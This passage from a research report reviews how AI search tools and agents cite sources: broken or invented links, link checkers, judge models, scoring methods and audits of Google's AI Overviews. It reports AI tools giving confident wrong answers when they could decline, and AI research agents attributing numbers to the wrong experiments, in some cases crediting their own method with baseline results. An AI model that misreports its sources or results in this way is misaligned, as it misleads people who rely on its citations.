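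These figures cover only confirmed failures. The tool marked between 10% and 20% of addresses as unknown, often because a site had blocked it or limited its requests. In an earlier sample of 600 unknown addresses, 11% were dead when checked with a full browser. At that rate, another 1 to 2% of all the addresses here would be dead. The paper also lists 1.8% of the addresses that GPT-5.1 proposed as likely inventions, which is hard to reconcile with a final failure rate of 0.6% unless the model dropped most of them before finishing.

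A model also has to act on the tool's warnings. GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, kept producing addresses the tool had already flagged. Some answers went through as many as 14 rounds of correction, and 7.5% of its final addresses still didn't work.

urlhealth checks only whether an address opens. A model that responds to every warning could still replace an invented address with a working one that has little to do with the sentence, and urlhealth would not flag the replacement.

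### Wrong articles, copies and garbled references

A working link can still lead to the wrong place. For Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in March 2025, Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar of the Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested eight AI search tools:

- ChatGPT Search
- Perplexity and Perplexity Pro
- DeepSeek Search
- Microsoft's Copilot
- Grok-2 and a test version of Grok-3
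- Google's Gemini

Researchers took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, gave every tool an extract from each article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. They deliberately kept the task easy by choosing extracts that brought up the original article among the first three results when pasted into an ordinary Google search.

When the tools couldn't answer accurately, they generally gave wrong or speculative answers instead of declining. A reader who followed the link in such an answer could end up on a real page about something else. Some links were made up, and others led to syndicated or copied versions of the article. A reader can still check the claim against a syndicated version if it has the same words, but the traffic and credit go to a different site. Licensing deals between publishers and AI companies didn't guarantee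 accurate citations.

These results come from testing tools from early 2025 on one narrow task, identifying an article from an extract. People rarely ask a chatbot to do this, so the test is a poor guide to how often links go wrong in ordinary answers.

Bad references can also end up in published reports. In October 2025 the accounting firm KPMG published *Total Experience*, a report on customer service and AI agents. The following June, GPTZero, which makes a tool for detecting made-up citations, examined the report's 45 citations. Only five pointed accurately to real sources, according to GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*. Another 28 had reworded titles or false details attached to a real source, and the last 12 were too vague or flawed to assess, according to a longer extract in Going Concern, an accounting news site.

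KPMG withdrew the report after the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service and other organisations said its claims about their use of AI were untrue (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*). The pattern of errors suggests that someone used an AI research tool without checking its output. But nobody has confirmed which system KPMG used or how much of the work the system did, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026).

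Most of KPMG's faulty citations referred to real sources but got details wrong. Rao and colleagues left such errors out of their counts, and a link checker can easily miss them, because a reference with the wrong title may still have a working link. Faulty citations also appear in academic papers. Rao and colleagues cite an audit of three language-technology conferences by Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, which found made-up references in 0.28% of papers in 2024 and 2.59% in 2025.

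### Pages that open without the evidence

A server can report success even when a page's content is missing. Zhang fetched 7,293 pages with simple software that doesn't run a page's scripts. About a fifth of the pages for which the server reported success lacked their main content. Some were empty frames that a script would have filled, and others were error messages or tests to keep out bots. Many of these pages would have displayed normally in a person's browser, while others were useless to everyone, but a basic link checker would have passed them all.

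Pages also change after a system cites them. Zhang revisited sources that AI systems had cited in 2023 for answers to the ExpertQA questions and used a judge model to compare the old evidence with the current page. Among the sources that had supported a claim and still loaded properly, 5.8% no longer supported it.

More often, the linked page may never have contained the evidence. Onweller and colleagues found that almost all of GPT-5.4's links worked, but the pages they led to supported its facts in only 47.7% of cases.

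## How support between a page and a sentence is scored

A figure such as 47.7% depends on a series of choices about what to count. Whether they use people or software, researchers who score citations go through roughly the same steps:

1. Split the answer into sentences or smaller claims.
2. Decide which of these need a source.
3. Fetch the pages cited for each one.
4. Judge whether the pages support it.
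5. Add up the results.

The way a text is split into claims can by itself change its score a great deal. In *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*, Cattan, Roit and colleagues (2024) give the example of a news summary about a man "who died of measles". The source article confirmed that he had measles but reported that the cause of death was still unknown. An older method split the summary into five claims, and the article supported only one (20%). Claims such as "The man died of measles" failed because they combined something true (a man died) with something unsupported (the cause). Cattan and colleagues instead split the summary into 12 small questions and answers, such as "Who died? A man", and the article supported seven (58%). The finer method shows more precisely where the error is, but its higher score doesn't mean the summary is less misleading.

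In ALCE, Gao and colleagues expect a citation for every sentence because they found that almost all sentences carried information. Worledge and colleagues leave out filler such as "Great question!". *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), an audit of Google's AI Overviews on health questions, also leaves out headings and disclaimers, and reports uncited factual statements separately. Reporting them separately favours a system that cites only its safest statements, unless readers look at both figures.

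Fetching is simple in ALCE, where each source is a 100-word passage. Whole web pages are often too long for a judge model to read at once. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, warn that giving the judge only the beginning of a page inflates the rate of unsupported citations severalfold. Agnoli and colleagues avoided this by having their software read each page in overlapping sections.

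### Recall and precision

In ALCE, a sentence gets a recall score of 1 if it has at least one citation and the cited passages, taken together, fully support it. Otherwise it gets 0. Citation recall is the average of these scores over all sentences.

Precision is scored for each citation. A citation gets 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not "irrelevant". It is irrelevant if both of these are true:

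- the passage does not support the sentence on its own; and
- the sentence's other citations still support it when this one is removed.

Suppose a chatbot writes five sentences about the Tarrow Bridge:

| Sentence | Citations | What the pages contain | Recall | Precise citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. The Tarrow Bridge opened in 1934. | [1] | [1] gives the year | 1 | 1 of 1 |
| B. It opened two years before the Marle Bridge. | [1][2] | [1] gives 1934; [2] gives 1936 for the Marle Bridge | 1 | 2 of 2 |
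| C. It is made of steel. | [3][4] | [3] names the material; [4] describes only the river | 1 | 1 of 2 |
| D. It cost £1.2 million. | [5] | [5] has nothing about the cost | 0 | 0 of 1 |
| E. The council repainted it in 2009. | none | – | 0 | – |

Three of the five sentences have full support, so recall is 3/5, or 0.60. Four of the six citations are precise, so precision is 4/6, or about 0.67. Both citations in B count as precise because the sentence needs both pages for full support. In C, [4] is not precise because [3] is enough without it.

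Gao and colleagues report the two scores separately. Later work, such as *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024), also combines them in a harmonic mean, known as F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here F1 is about 0.63. If the chatbot deleted [5], precision would rise to 4/5 and F1 to about 0.69, although no more of the text would be supported. The reader would benefit slightly, by no longer wasting time on a useless page.

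Copied text scores well on both citation recall and citation precision. When Gao and colleagues used the first two sentences of the top search result as the answer and cited that result, recall and precision were both 98.7 out of 100. The score for correct content was only 18.9, compared with 40.4 for ChatGPT's own answers. ALCE therefore also scores correctness and fluency.

The rule for irrelevant citations is designed to allow extra sources, because people often cite more than one for an important claim such as medical advice. If [4] had also named the material, both citations in C would have counted. But the rule can go wrong when each page supports only part of a sentence. Suppose B also cited [6], another page with the 1934 date. The rule would mark both [1] and [6] as irrelevant, because either could be removed and the other would still supply the date, even though the sentence needs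 one of them. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) criticises ALCE for this and redefines precision to allow overlapping sources.

### What partial support is worth

The original Tarrow sentence, which gave the year and the cost together, gets nothing in ALCE because its page supports only the year.

It would get half a mark under the rules of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which runs shared tests of search systems. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) gave 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. They checked only the first citation in each sentence because reading every cited passage would have cost too much. By those rules, the five sentences in the table would earn 1, 0.5, 1, 0 and 0. Recall would be 2.5/5, or 0.50, and precision 2.5/4, or about 0.63.

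Agnoli and colleagues treated each paragraph or bullet point as one statement and counted it as supported if at least half of its factual sentences were. If the chatbot had put the year and the cost in separate sentences of one bullet point, the whole bullet point would have counted as supported. The same two facts, checked against the same page, could therefore receive no credit, half credit or full credit.

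### Judge models and their mistakes

People can check a few hundred citations by hand, but large studies involve many thousands, so most of these studies use a judge model. Some judges are entailment classifiers, which learn from pairs of texts that people have labelled. Given a source and a sentence, the classifier in ALCE returns 1 if the sentence follows from the source and 0 if not. Other judges are general language models given written instructions. Thakur and colleagues gave GPT-4o one sentence and one passage at a time, suggested the "according to" test, and asked it to choose full, partial or no support.

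To find out how good a judge is, researchers compare it with people on a sample. The percentage of matching labels can be misleading. If 95% of citations are good, a judge that accepts everything will match people 95% of the time. Many studies therefore report Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

ALCE's classifier agreed with people on 85.1% of recall decisions (kappa 0.70) and 77.6% of precision decisions (kappa 0.53), where a kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. People disagreed with about a third of its decisions to mark a citation as irrelevant, largely because the classifier couldn't detect partial support.

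Agreement can be much higher when the evidence is a quotation. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) compared a judge model with two people on 70 pairs of clinical claims and quotations. The judge's kappa was 0.86 with one person and 0.81 with the other, and the kappa between the two people was 0.85. Most of the judge's disagreements with them were about whether support was full or partial.

The TREC comparison was larger, and agreement was lower. People and GPT-4o independently assigned one of the three labels to each of 6,742 sentences and agreed on 56% of them. On another 4,165 sentences, people saw GPT-4o's label before choosing, and agreement was 72%, perhaps partly because people deferred to that label. GPT-4o was more lenient than people in the independent comparison, where it found no support in 1,211 cases and they found none in 2,338.

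Another person reread 537 of the disagreements and sided with GPT-4o about half the time and with the original assessor about a third. Some assessors had missed a supporting sentence in the middle or at the end of a passage. Others had accepted claims that the passage didn't support, perhaps because they already knew something about the topic. GPT-4o sometimes rated a sentence as partially supported when it only shared a theme with the passage, and it confused similar terms, such as police and security specialists. It also sometimes overlooked the end of a sentence, where the unsupported cost appears in the original Tarrow sentence.

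Still, GPT-4o and the human assessors ranked the 45 competing systems in a similar order, so a judge can be useful for comparing systems even when its verdicts on individual citations are unreliable.

The measured failure rate also depends heavily on how strict the judge is. Goo and colleagues gave the same cited answers to five judges, and the share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%. They also tested the judges on 208 scientific claims that people had labelled. The most lenient judge accepted 90% of the supported claims but caught only 54% of the unsupported ones. The strictest caught 97% of the unsupported claims but accepted only 25% of the supported ones, so many of the 18% of citations it rejected were probably good.

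The judges also disagreed about which citations to flag, so a stricter judge's list wasn't simply a lenient judge's list with more citations added. When Goo and colleagues compared three of the judges on 300 sentences, one judge accepted 60 to 80% of the citations that another flagged. They conclude that rates from two papers can't be compared unless both used the same judge and procedure, a demanding standard that the sixfold range justifies.

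A single accuracy score can hide which kinds of errors a model makes. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested eight language models on 624 claims and citations, many with deliberate errors. One claim described a Taylor series as a finite sum and cited a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite one. On factual support, kappa ranged from 0.58 to 0.70 and no model was clearly the best, but models with similar overall scores differed in how often they accepted bad citations and rejected good ones.

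Those differences matter most when developers use a judge to improve a system. In one of Gao and colleagues' experiments, ChatGPT wrote four answers to each question, and the system kept the one with the highest citation recall according to the classifier. Without this selection, the classifier's and human raters' recall scores were almost equal, at 75.3 and 74.7. For the chosen answers, they were 83.9 and 79.3, because selecting by the classifier's score also favored answers it had scored too high.

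### Correcting a rate for judge error

If researchers know how often a judge makes each type of mistake, they can estimate the rate that people would have found. Agnoli and colleagues did this for HallOumi, the open entailment classifier in their health audit. Two people checked 100 statements between them, with these results:

| | Classifier: supported | Classifier: not supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
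| People: supported | 51 | 16 | 67 |
| People: not supported | 3 | 30 | 33 |
| Total | 54 | 46 | 100 |

The classifier accepted 51 of the 67 supported statements, a sensitivity of 76.1%, and rejected 30 of the 33 unsupported ones, a specificity of 90.9%. Of its 19 mistakes, 16 were rejections of statements that people accepted, so its raw figures were too low.

The share that a judge accepts has two parts: supported statements that it rightly accepts, and unsupported ones that it wrongly accepts. If p is the true share of supported statements, then:

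observed = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

p = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the full audit, the classifier accepted 47.1% of the cited statements that it could score. The corrected rate is therefore:

(0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) ≈ 0.567, or 56.7%

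The correction adds almost ten percentage points, but it is imprecise because only 100 statements were checked. Agnoli and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 45.3% to 68.6%. The specificity is especially uncertain because it is based on only 33 statements. If the classifier had wrongly accepted five of them instead of three, the corrected rate would have been 52.4%. The formula also treats the human labels as correct. The two people judged different statements, so their labels can't show how often they would have agreed.

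The correction also assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate in the sample as in the full set. Goo and colleagues showed that a similar assumption can fail. They set a judge's threshold so that it caught 90% of unsupported citations in one dataset, where the wrong passages came from elsewhere in the same scientific paper and were easy to spot. The same threshold caught only 37% of the claims that people had labelled as unsupported in another dataset. Those passages were on the right topic but didn't support the claim, as is often the case with real citation errors. The assumption was safer for Agnoli and colleagues because they drew their sample from the audit itself. Even so, a corrected rate applies to the whole set and doesn't show which verdicts were wrong.

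### Facts from two pages, and inference

Worledge and colleagues give the example of a sentence stating that Jupiter's largest moon, Ganymede, has a diameter of 5,268 km. One cited page describes Ganymede as the largest moon in the solar system, and the other gives its diameter. A judge has to read both pages and work out that the largest moon in the solar system must also be Jupiter's largest.

ALCE's classifier reads all the cited passages together, so it can count such a sentence as supported. A judge that reads one page at a time can rate it as partially supported at most. As Agnoli and colleagues used it, HallOumi accepted a sentence only if one section of one page supported it, so it was likely to reject a fact that depended on two pages or on two distant parts of a long page. This may explain some of the 16 statements that people accepted and HallOumi rejected.

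People and models differ on when a claim goes beyond a fair inference from its source. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that a human annotator considered supported. The study attributes this to the model applying the category for overstated claims more strictly than the annotator did. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites other research in which the ranking of citation judges depended on what counted as an error.

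### Pages the judge can't read

When software can't read a cited page, counting the citation as unsupported would penalize the AI system for a failure in the check, but leaving the citation out can also distort the score.

Agnoli and colleagues counted a statement as supported if any readable cited page supported it. If none did and at least one cited page was unreadable, they excluded the statement. This excluded 2,618 statements and left 12,175 to score. Because a statement with an unreadable source could count as supported but never as unsupported, the rule may inflate the system's score. The uncorrected support rate was 47.1%, but it would have been 38.8% if all the excluded statements were unsupported and 56.5% if all were supported. The unreadable pages therefore make the rate about as uncertain as the classifier's mistakes do.

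### The right number for the wrong thing

Suppose the page cited for the Tarrow Bridge's £1.2 million cost gives that figure as the price of repairs in 1988. A search for the number would find it, and a hurried reader might accept the citation.

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, studied this kind of error in scientific papers written by AI agents. The agents had run experiments and left result files, so the researchers could trace the numbers in each paper to the files. They labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers. After they excluded settings and extraction errors, 53 of the remaining 211 numbers lacked support. Only six of those were missing from the files, while the other 47 were there but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. After adjustment for sampling, about 81% of the unsupported numbers were misattributed in this way.

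One paper reported an error of 0.045 for its proposed method, but in the files 0.045 was the standard deviation from a different experiment. Another gave 1.57 as a multiplier for the number of operations a quantum circuit needed, but the matching entry was a running time of 1.57 seconds. In other cases, an agent credited its own method with a result from the baseline that method was meant to beat.

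Searching the files for each number was almost useless as a check because it accepted 87 to 95% of the unsupported numbers. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same extracts as the human annotators, accepted 95% of the properly sourced numbers but also 19 of the 47 misattributed ones.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter checker that uses no language model. It compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels attached to the same value in the files. It then repeats the comparison with ten nearby values, which for 0.4583 run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The checker certifies the number only if the labels match well enough and the real value scores higher than all ten alternatives. People could trace 78 of the 85 numbers it certified. They could also trace more than half of those it did not, so a number that fails may still be correct.

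The study covered result files, which can contain thousands of similar values, so misattribution may be less common when a chatbot cites an ordinary web page. But the same error can occur with a page that lists several prices, dates or percentages, and a judge that checks only whether the figure appears on the page will miss it.

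## How often cited pages support the sentences

Researchers' estimates of the share of supported statements in AI answers range from 2.5% to 89%, partly because some systems cite much better than others. But three audits of Google's AI Overviews within one year found about 57%, 67% and 89%, so much of the spread probably comes from what the researchers counted and how.

### Four search engines in 2023

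Later audits often refer to *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), which dates from the early months of AI search. The study tested Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat with 1,450 questions, ranging from old Google searches to essay topics from the entrance exam for All Souls College, Oxford. Thirty-four paid annotators applied the "according to" test to each sentence that made a claim about the world.

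The cited pages fully supported 51.5% of those sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Without YouChat, the first figure would be 65%. YouChat often gave no citations, and only 11.1% of its sentences had full support, compared with 58.7% to 68.7% for the other three engines.

Support also varied with the type of question, averaging 63.4% for Google searches with a short factual answer and 44.3% for the All Souls essay topics. Liu and colleagues think that when a search finds no page that directly answers the question, the engine writes sentences that no page supports.

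An engine wrote that the James Webb Space Telescope had captured the first direct image of an exoplanet, and cited a NASA page that was instead about the telescope confirming its first exoplanet. Someone who asked because they knew little about the telescope would have had trouble noticing the difference.

The annotators also rated how useful each answer seemed, before they checked its citations. Bing Chat had the most accurate citations (89.5%) and the lowest rating for usefulness (4.34 out of 5). YouChat had the least accurate citations (63.6%) and the highest rating (4.62). Across the four engines, the correlation between citation precision and perceived usefulness was −0.96.

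Liu and colleagues suggest that copying explains why the engines with better citations were rated less useful. Bing Chat stayed closest to the wording of its sources, even when they didn't answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied sentences about biological evolution. The explanation is plausible, but the correlation is based on only four engines, whose usefulness ratings differed by less than a third of a point. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that well-cited answers seem less useful in general.

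### Research agents and news answers in 2025

By 2025, researchers were testing newer chatbots and research agents. SourceCheckup checked whether cited sources supported medical statements. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, reports that in SourceCheckup's tests, links sometimes worked but the linked pages didn't fully support the statements, even when models used retrieval.

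*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested nine public systems in August 2025 on 303 questions. Of these, 168 were on contested topics and the rest came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. GPT-5 split each answer into statements, set aside those that didn't help answer the question, and compared the remaining statements with every source the answer listed, including sources the statement didn't cite.

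| Research agent | Sources listed per answer | Relevant statements without support | Citations that supported their statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 18.3 | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemini deep research | 33.2 | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| YouChat deep research | 57.2 | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 3.6 | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity deep research | 7.7 | 97.5% | 58.0% |

*Results for research agents in August 2025, from Narayanan Venkit and colleagues.*

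A long list of sources didn't guarantee that an answer's statements were supported. YouChat listed the most sources but never cited two thirds of them, and three quarters of its relevant statements had no support from any source on the list.

Some of these figures are hard to reconcile. Perplexity's answers averaged about 30 statements and six citations, and 58% of the citations were accurate, or three to four per answer. Yet the rate of unsupported statements implies only one supported, relevant statement in every six answers. Both figures can be right only if nearly all the accurate citations belonged to statements that GPT-5 had excluded as irrelevant. The paper also gives two figures for Gemini's citation accuracy, 50.3% in the table and 40.3% in the text.

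GPT-5's verdicts correlated only moderately (0.62) with those of human annotators on 100 checks. The gap between GPT-5's agent and the others is probably too wide for wrong verdicts to explain, but the exact percentages are not very reliable.

In a larger test, journalists from 22 public service media organisations in 18 countries worked with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) to assess news answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU, 2025) reported serious sourcing problems in 31% of responses and at least one significant problem of any kind in 45%.

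One product again had a large effect on the average. The EBU and BBC found significant sourcing problems in 72% of Gemini's responses and in fewer than 25% of those from each of the other assistants.

The 31% is the share of responses that the journalists judged to have sourcing problems, not the share of unsupported sentences. These problems included missing attributions as well as misleading and incorrect ones, so a response could fail for omitting a source even if everything it said was true.

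The results suggest some improvement. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, reports that 51% of responses had significant problems in a BBC study from February 2025, compared with 37% in the EBU study. The 37% presumably covers only the BBC's part of the EBU study, since the overall figure was 45%.

### AI Overviews in 2026

The New York Times asked Oumi, a startup that sells tools for building AI models, to test Google's AI Overviews. Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025 and repeated them in February 2026, after Google moved the feature from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with known answers.

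*How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Miami Herald's reprint of another newspaper's article, reports that the overviews' accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, while the share of correct answers whose links didn't fully support them rose from 37% to 56%.

Oumi's own account, *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), instead charts the last two figures as shares of all 158 questions for which Oumi obtained usable overviews in both rounds, including those that Google answered incorrectly. As shares of correct answers, they would be about 42% and 60%.

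The correction doesn't change the main finding. In a larger sample of 1,609 overviews from February, 57% of the correct answers contained at least one unsupported claim. A rise of 19 percentage points is also unlikely to be chance, even with only 158 questions. But those questions are a small, selected part of the full set, so the size of the rise is uncertain.

Google sometimes linked to the right page and still got the answer wrong. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, it linked to the organisation's website, which lists him, but said there was no record of his induction.

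Google spokesperson Ned Adriance said the study had "serious holes". He objected that SimpleQA contains incorrect answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, SimpleQA includes only questions that at least one AI model had failed in an earlier screening. Webb replies that Gemini models score within about 3% of their SimpleQA results on Google's corrected version.

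Wrong answers in the benchmark could distort the accuracy figures, but they have little effect on the support figures, because Oumi measured support by comparing claims with the cited text. The objection about unusual questions is stronger because it applies to both measures.

Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery ran 55,393 searches that were trending on Google in the United States, about half of them on sport, and received 7,583 overviews (*Measuring Google AI Overviews*, 2026). They used xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast to divide the overviews into short claims and compare each claim with the text of all the pages the overview cited.

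Of 98,020 claims, 11.0% lacked support. For 7.0%, none of the cited pages mentioned the claim. For another 2.7%, a cited page contradicted the claim, and for 1.4% the cited pages contradicted one another. One overview described Artemis II as a crewed mission that orbits the Moon, but according to a cited page, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

The lowest support rate came from health questions. Between 16 and 18 September 2026, Agnoli and colleagues sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations. After correction, the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements that cited them.

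A further 20.8% of all statements were factual but had no citation. If those count as failures too, the cited pages supported only about 40% of the factual statements that could be assessed. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The overview included advice to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages gave.

The overview had no citations for 6.4% of the questions that Agnoli and colleagues classed as low risk and 17.6% of those they classed as high risk. Much of the difference seems to come from long questions, since the rates were 4.3% and 7.5% among single questions of 44 words or fewer.

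| | Oumi | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Difficult factual questions | Trending searches | Health conversations |
| Date in 2026 | February | March–April | September |
| Overviews scored | 1,609 | 7,491 | 3,474 |
| Unit | Claim | Claim | Paragraph or bullet point |
| Text the judge read | Extracts that the links pointed to | Every page cited in the overview | Pages cited for that paragraph |
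| Judge | HallOumi++ | Grok 4.1 Fast | HallOumi |
| Supported | 67% | 89.0% | 47.1%, or 56.7% after correction |

*Three audits of AI Overviews. Oumi's figures are from Webb.*

### Why audits of the same product disagree

Oumi's 56% is the share of answers with at least one unsupported claim, while the 11% from Xu and colleagues is the share of individual claims that were unsupported. In the trending searches, only 41.9% of overviews had support for every claim, so by Oumi's measure the figure would be 58%.

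The close match between 56% and 58% is partly a coincidence. The overviews for trending searches averaged about 13 claims, while those in Oumi's larger sample averaged three. A longer answer has more chances to include something unsupported. For trending searches, 11% of claims lacked support, compared with 33% for Oumi's questions.

The studies checked claims against different amounts of text. Google's links often point to a particular passage on a page. Oumi compared claims with those passages, so evidence elsewhere on the page didn't count. Xu and colleagues accepted support from anywhere on any page the overview cited. Agnoli and colleagues also read whole pages, but accepted only those cited for the paragraph in question.

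These rules suit different purposes. A reader who clicks the link beside a sentence and reads the page does roughly what Agnoli and colleagues did. To match the check on trending searches, the reader would have to read about eight pages, the average number cited in an overview.

The measured support rate depends on how strictly support is judged. Xu and colleagues counted a claim as supported even if the cited pages backed it only in broader or less specific terms. In one example they counted as supported, an overview said that the 2026 Oscars ceremony would end at around 10:30 p.m. The cited pages gave that time for the 2025 ceremony and noted that the event usually lasts about three and a half hours. Without such cases, the support rate would fall from 89.0% to 84.6%.

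Human annotators agreed with Grok on 98 of 100 verdicts, and in the other two Grok overstated how well the source supported the sentence. HallOumi was too strict in the health audit. Oumi used a newer version of HallOumi, so two of the three audits may share some errors.

Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of claims in their health category, which contained only 74 overviews. Agnoli and colleagues found a much lower rate, and suggest that this is partly because their questions were more complex.

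The results suggest that question complexity explains only a small part of the gap. Before correction, support was 52.2% for the least complex questions, 46.3% for the most complex, and 49.9% for short, single questions. Even the simplest HealthBench question may be harder than a trending search, but the differences in the judge and the permitted pages probably matter more.

Xu and colleagues left out social media pages, which their software couldn't read and which made up about 14% of the citations. If those pages supported every claim counted as unsupported in the overviews that cited them, the share of claims without support would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. The health audit was also uncertain because software couldn't read some of the cited pages.

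Cited pages supported only 48.2% of claims in the category that included weather searches, largely because forecasts changed after Google answered and before the researchers copied the page. Some of the unsupported claims were probably correct when Google made them.

AI search engines also change their sources from one search to the next. Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, describes a study that repeated searches on four engines over 45 days. The overlap between sources from different days was about 0.34 to 0.42, where 1 would mean identical lists. A reader who repeats a search to check one answer may therefore find different links. The variation matters less for an average over thousands of questions.

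### Evidence that the answer didn't cite

A cited page can fail to support a sentence even when the system found another page that does. Amani and colleagues looked for such pages in chat histories donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, which included the search results behind many answers. They also ran 1,000 of the users' prompts through newer models, using the companies' developer services.

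They divided the answers into claims and used judge models to look for support in four steps:

- The citation immediately after the claim supported 30 to 46% of claims.
- Another citation in the same answer supported a further substantial share.
- A search result that the answer didn't cite supported 14 to 53% for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok.
- The judges found no support in any of these pages for at least 15 to 20% of claims.

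The ranges cover different systems and both parts of the study. On these figures, a reader who opened only the nearest link would find support for fewer than half of the claims. Some of the missing evidence would be behind another link in the answer, but the rest would be on pages the answer did not cite.

Some chatbots cite few of the pages their searches return. In the donated conversations, Grok's answers cited on average 0.7 of about 41 pages, and ChatGPT's cited four of about 28. Citing more of the search results could make some claims easier to check without changing the answer, but a matching search result doesn't prove that the model used it.

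The researchers used a different judge for each company's chatbot to avoid sharing donated conversations between companies. This protected the users, but it makes comparisons between chatbots unreliable because one judge may be stricter than another.

The check on the judges also covered only 30 examples. The judges agreed with the majority of three people on 93% of those examples, but the people often disagreed with one another, scoring only 0.167 on a version of kappa for more than two people. The broad pattern is therefore more credible than the exact shares.

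### Whether better-supported answers are more accurate

The health audit also compared citation support with medical quality. The researchers removed the links so that the citations couldn't influence the scores, then had GPT-4.1 score the overviews against the physicians' criteria. The overviews earned 39.3% of the available points for accuracy and completeness.

Agnoli and colleagues found no relation between the share of supported statements in an overview and its score (correlation 0.01). Overviews without citations scored 40.4% on average, about the same as the 39.2% for those with citations. The short, single questions did show a correlation, but at 0.06 it was too weak to help a reader judge an answer.

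The result partly reflects what the physicians asked for. Of the accuracy points that overviews lost, 89% were for omissions, which can't be detected by checking the sentences that are present. The comparison also scored each overview as a whole, so it doesn't show whether individual unsupported statements were more likely to be false.

Amani and colleagues compared individual claims and found that, in ChatGPT's answers, those supported by the nearest citation scored 3.47 out of 5 for factual accuracy, while those with no support in the citations or search results scored 2.84. But GPT-4o-mini assigned these scores using web search, so it may have given higher scores to claims that were easy to confirm online.

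Both findings can be right. An unsupported claim may be more likely to be wrong, even if the overall share of supported claims is a weak indicator of whether a patient received complete and correct advice.

### Which comparisons are fair

Comparisons are safest within a single audit, where the questions, the unit scored and the judge stay the same, such as those between the four search engines in 2023 or between Oumi's two rounds on the same 158 questions. Even these can mislead if the researchers could read a much larger share of one system's sources than another's.

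The support rates of 51.5% in 2023 and 89% in 2026 are not directly comparable because the two studies measured support differently. Liu and colleagues counted uncited sentences as failures and required support from a sentence's own citations. Xu and colleagues scored smaller claims and accepted support from any page the overview cited.

The health audit's figure of about 40% is more comparable to the 2023 measure, because the audit also counted uncited statements as failures and considered only the attached citations. But its questions were mostly harder, and it accepted a paragraph if half of the factual sentences had support. Neither figure shows whether citations have improved since 2023.

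Human writers also misreport the works they cite, and researchers have long checked scholarly papers for such errors. But none of these audits of AI Overviews applied the same checks to human writing, so they can't show whether Google's citations are better or worse than a human author's.

To check for quotation errors, researchers take the citations a scholar gave and see whether each source says what the scholar claims. The nearest equivalent for AI is citation precision, such as the 74.5% from 2023. Citation recall would be an unfair comparison, because Liu and colleagues expected a source even for "The Pope is Catholic", while scholars don't cite everything they write.

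To compare people and AI systems properly, researchers would need to give both the same questions, hide who wrote each answer, and apply the same standard of support. The Decoder raises a more practical question for Google's users, which is whether they get more correct information than they would from ordinary search results. Oumi didn't test this.

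## Whether the model used the source it cites

A cited page can support a sentence even if the model didn't use the page to write it, as in the earlier example about Germany's capital. Such a citation is correct, but the model would have written the same sentence without the page.

To detect citations to sources the model did not use, researchers have to change the documents and check how the answer and its citations change. Wallat and colleagues suggested altering the relevant fact in the cited document, which should lead the model to write a different sentence or use other evidence. They also suggested adding irrelevant material, which should leave the citation in place if the answer stays the same.

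### Planting words in the wrong passage

Wallat and colleagues tried the second idea on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to cite documents. They took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another document, and asked the same question again. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered document for it in 12% of cases if the document was random, 57% if the system had retrieved the document but not cited it, and 55% if the first answer had cited the document for something else.

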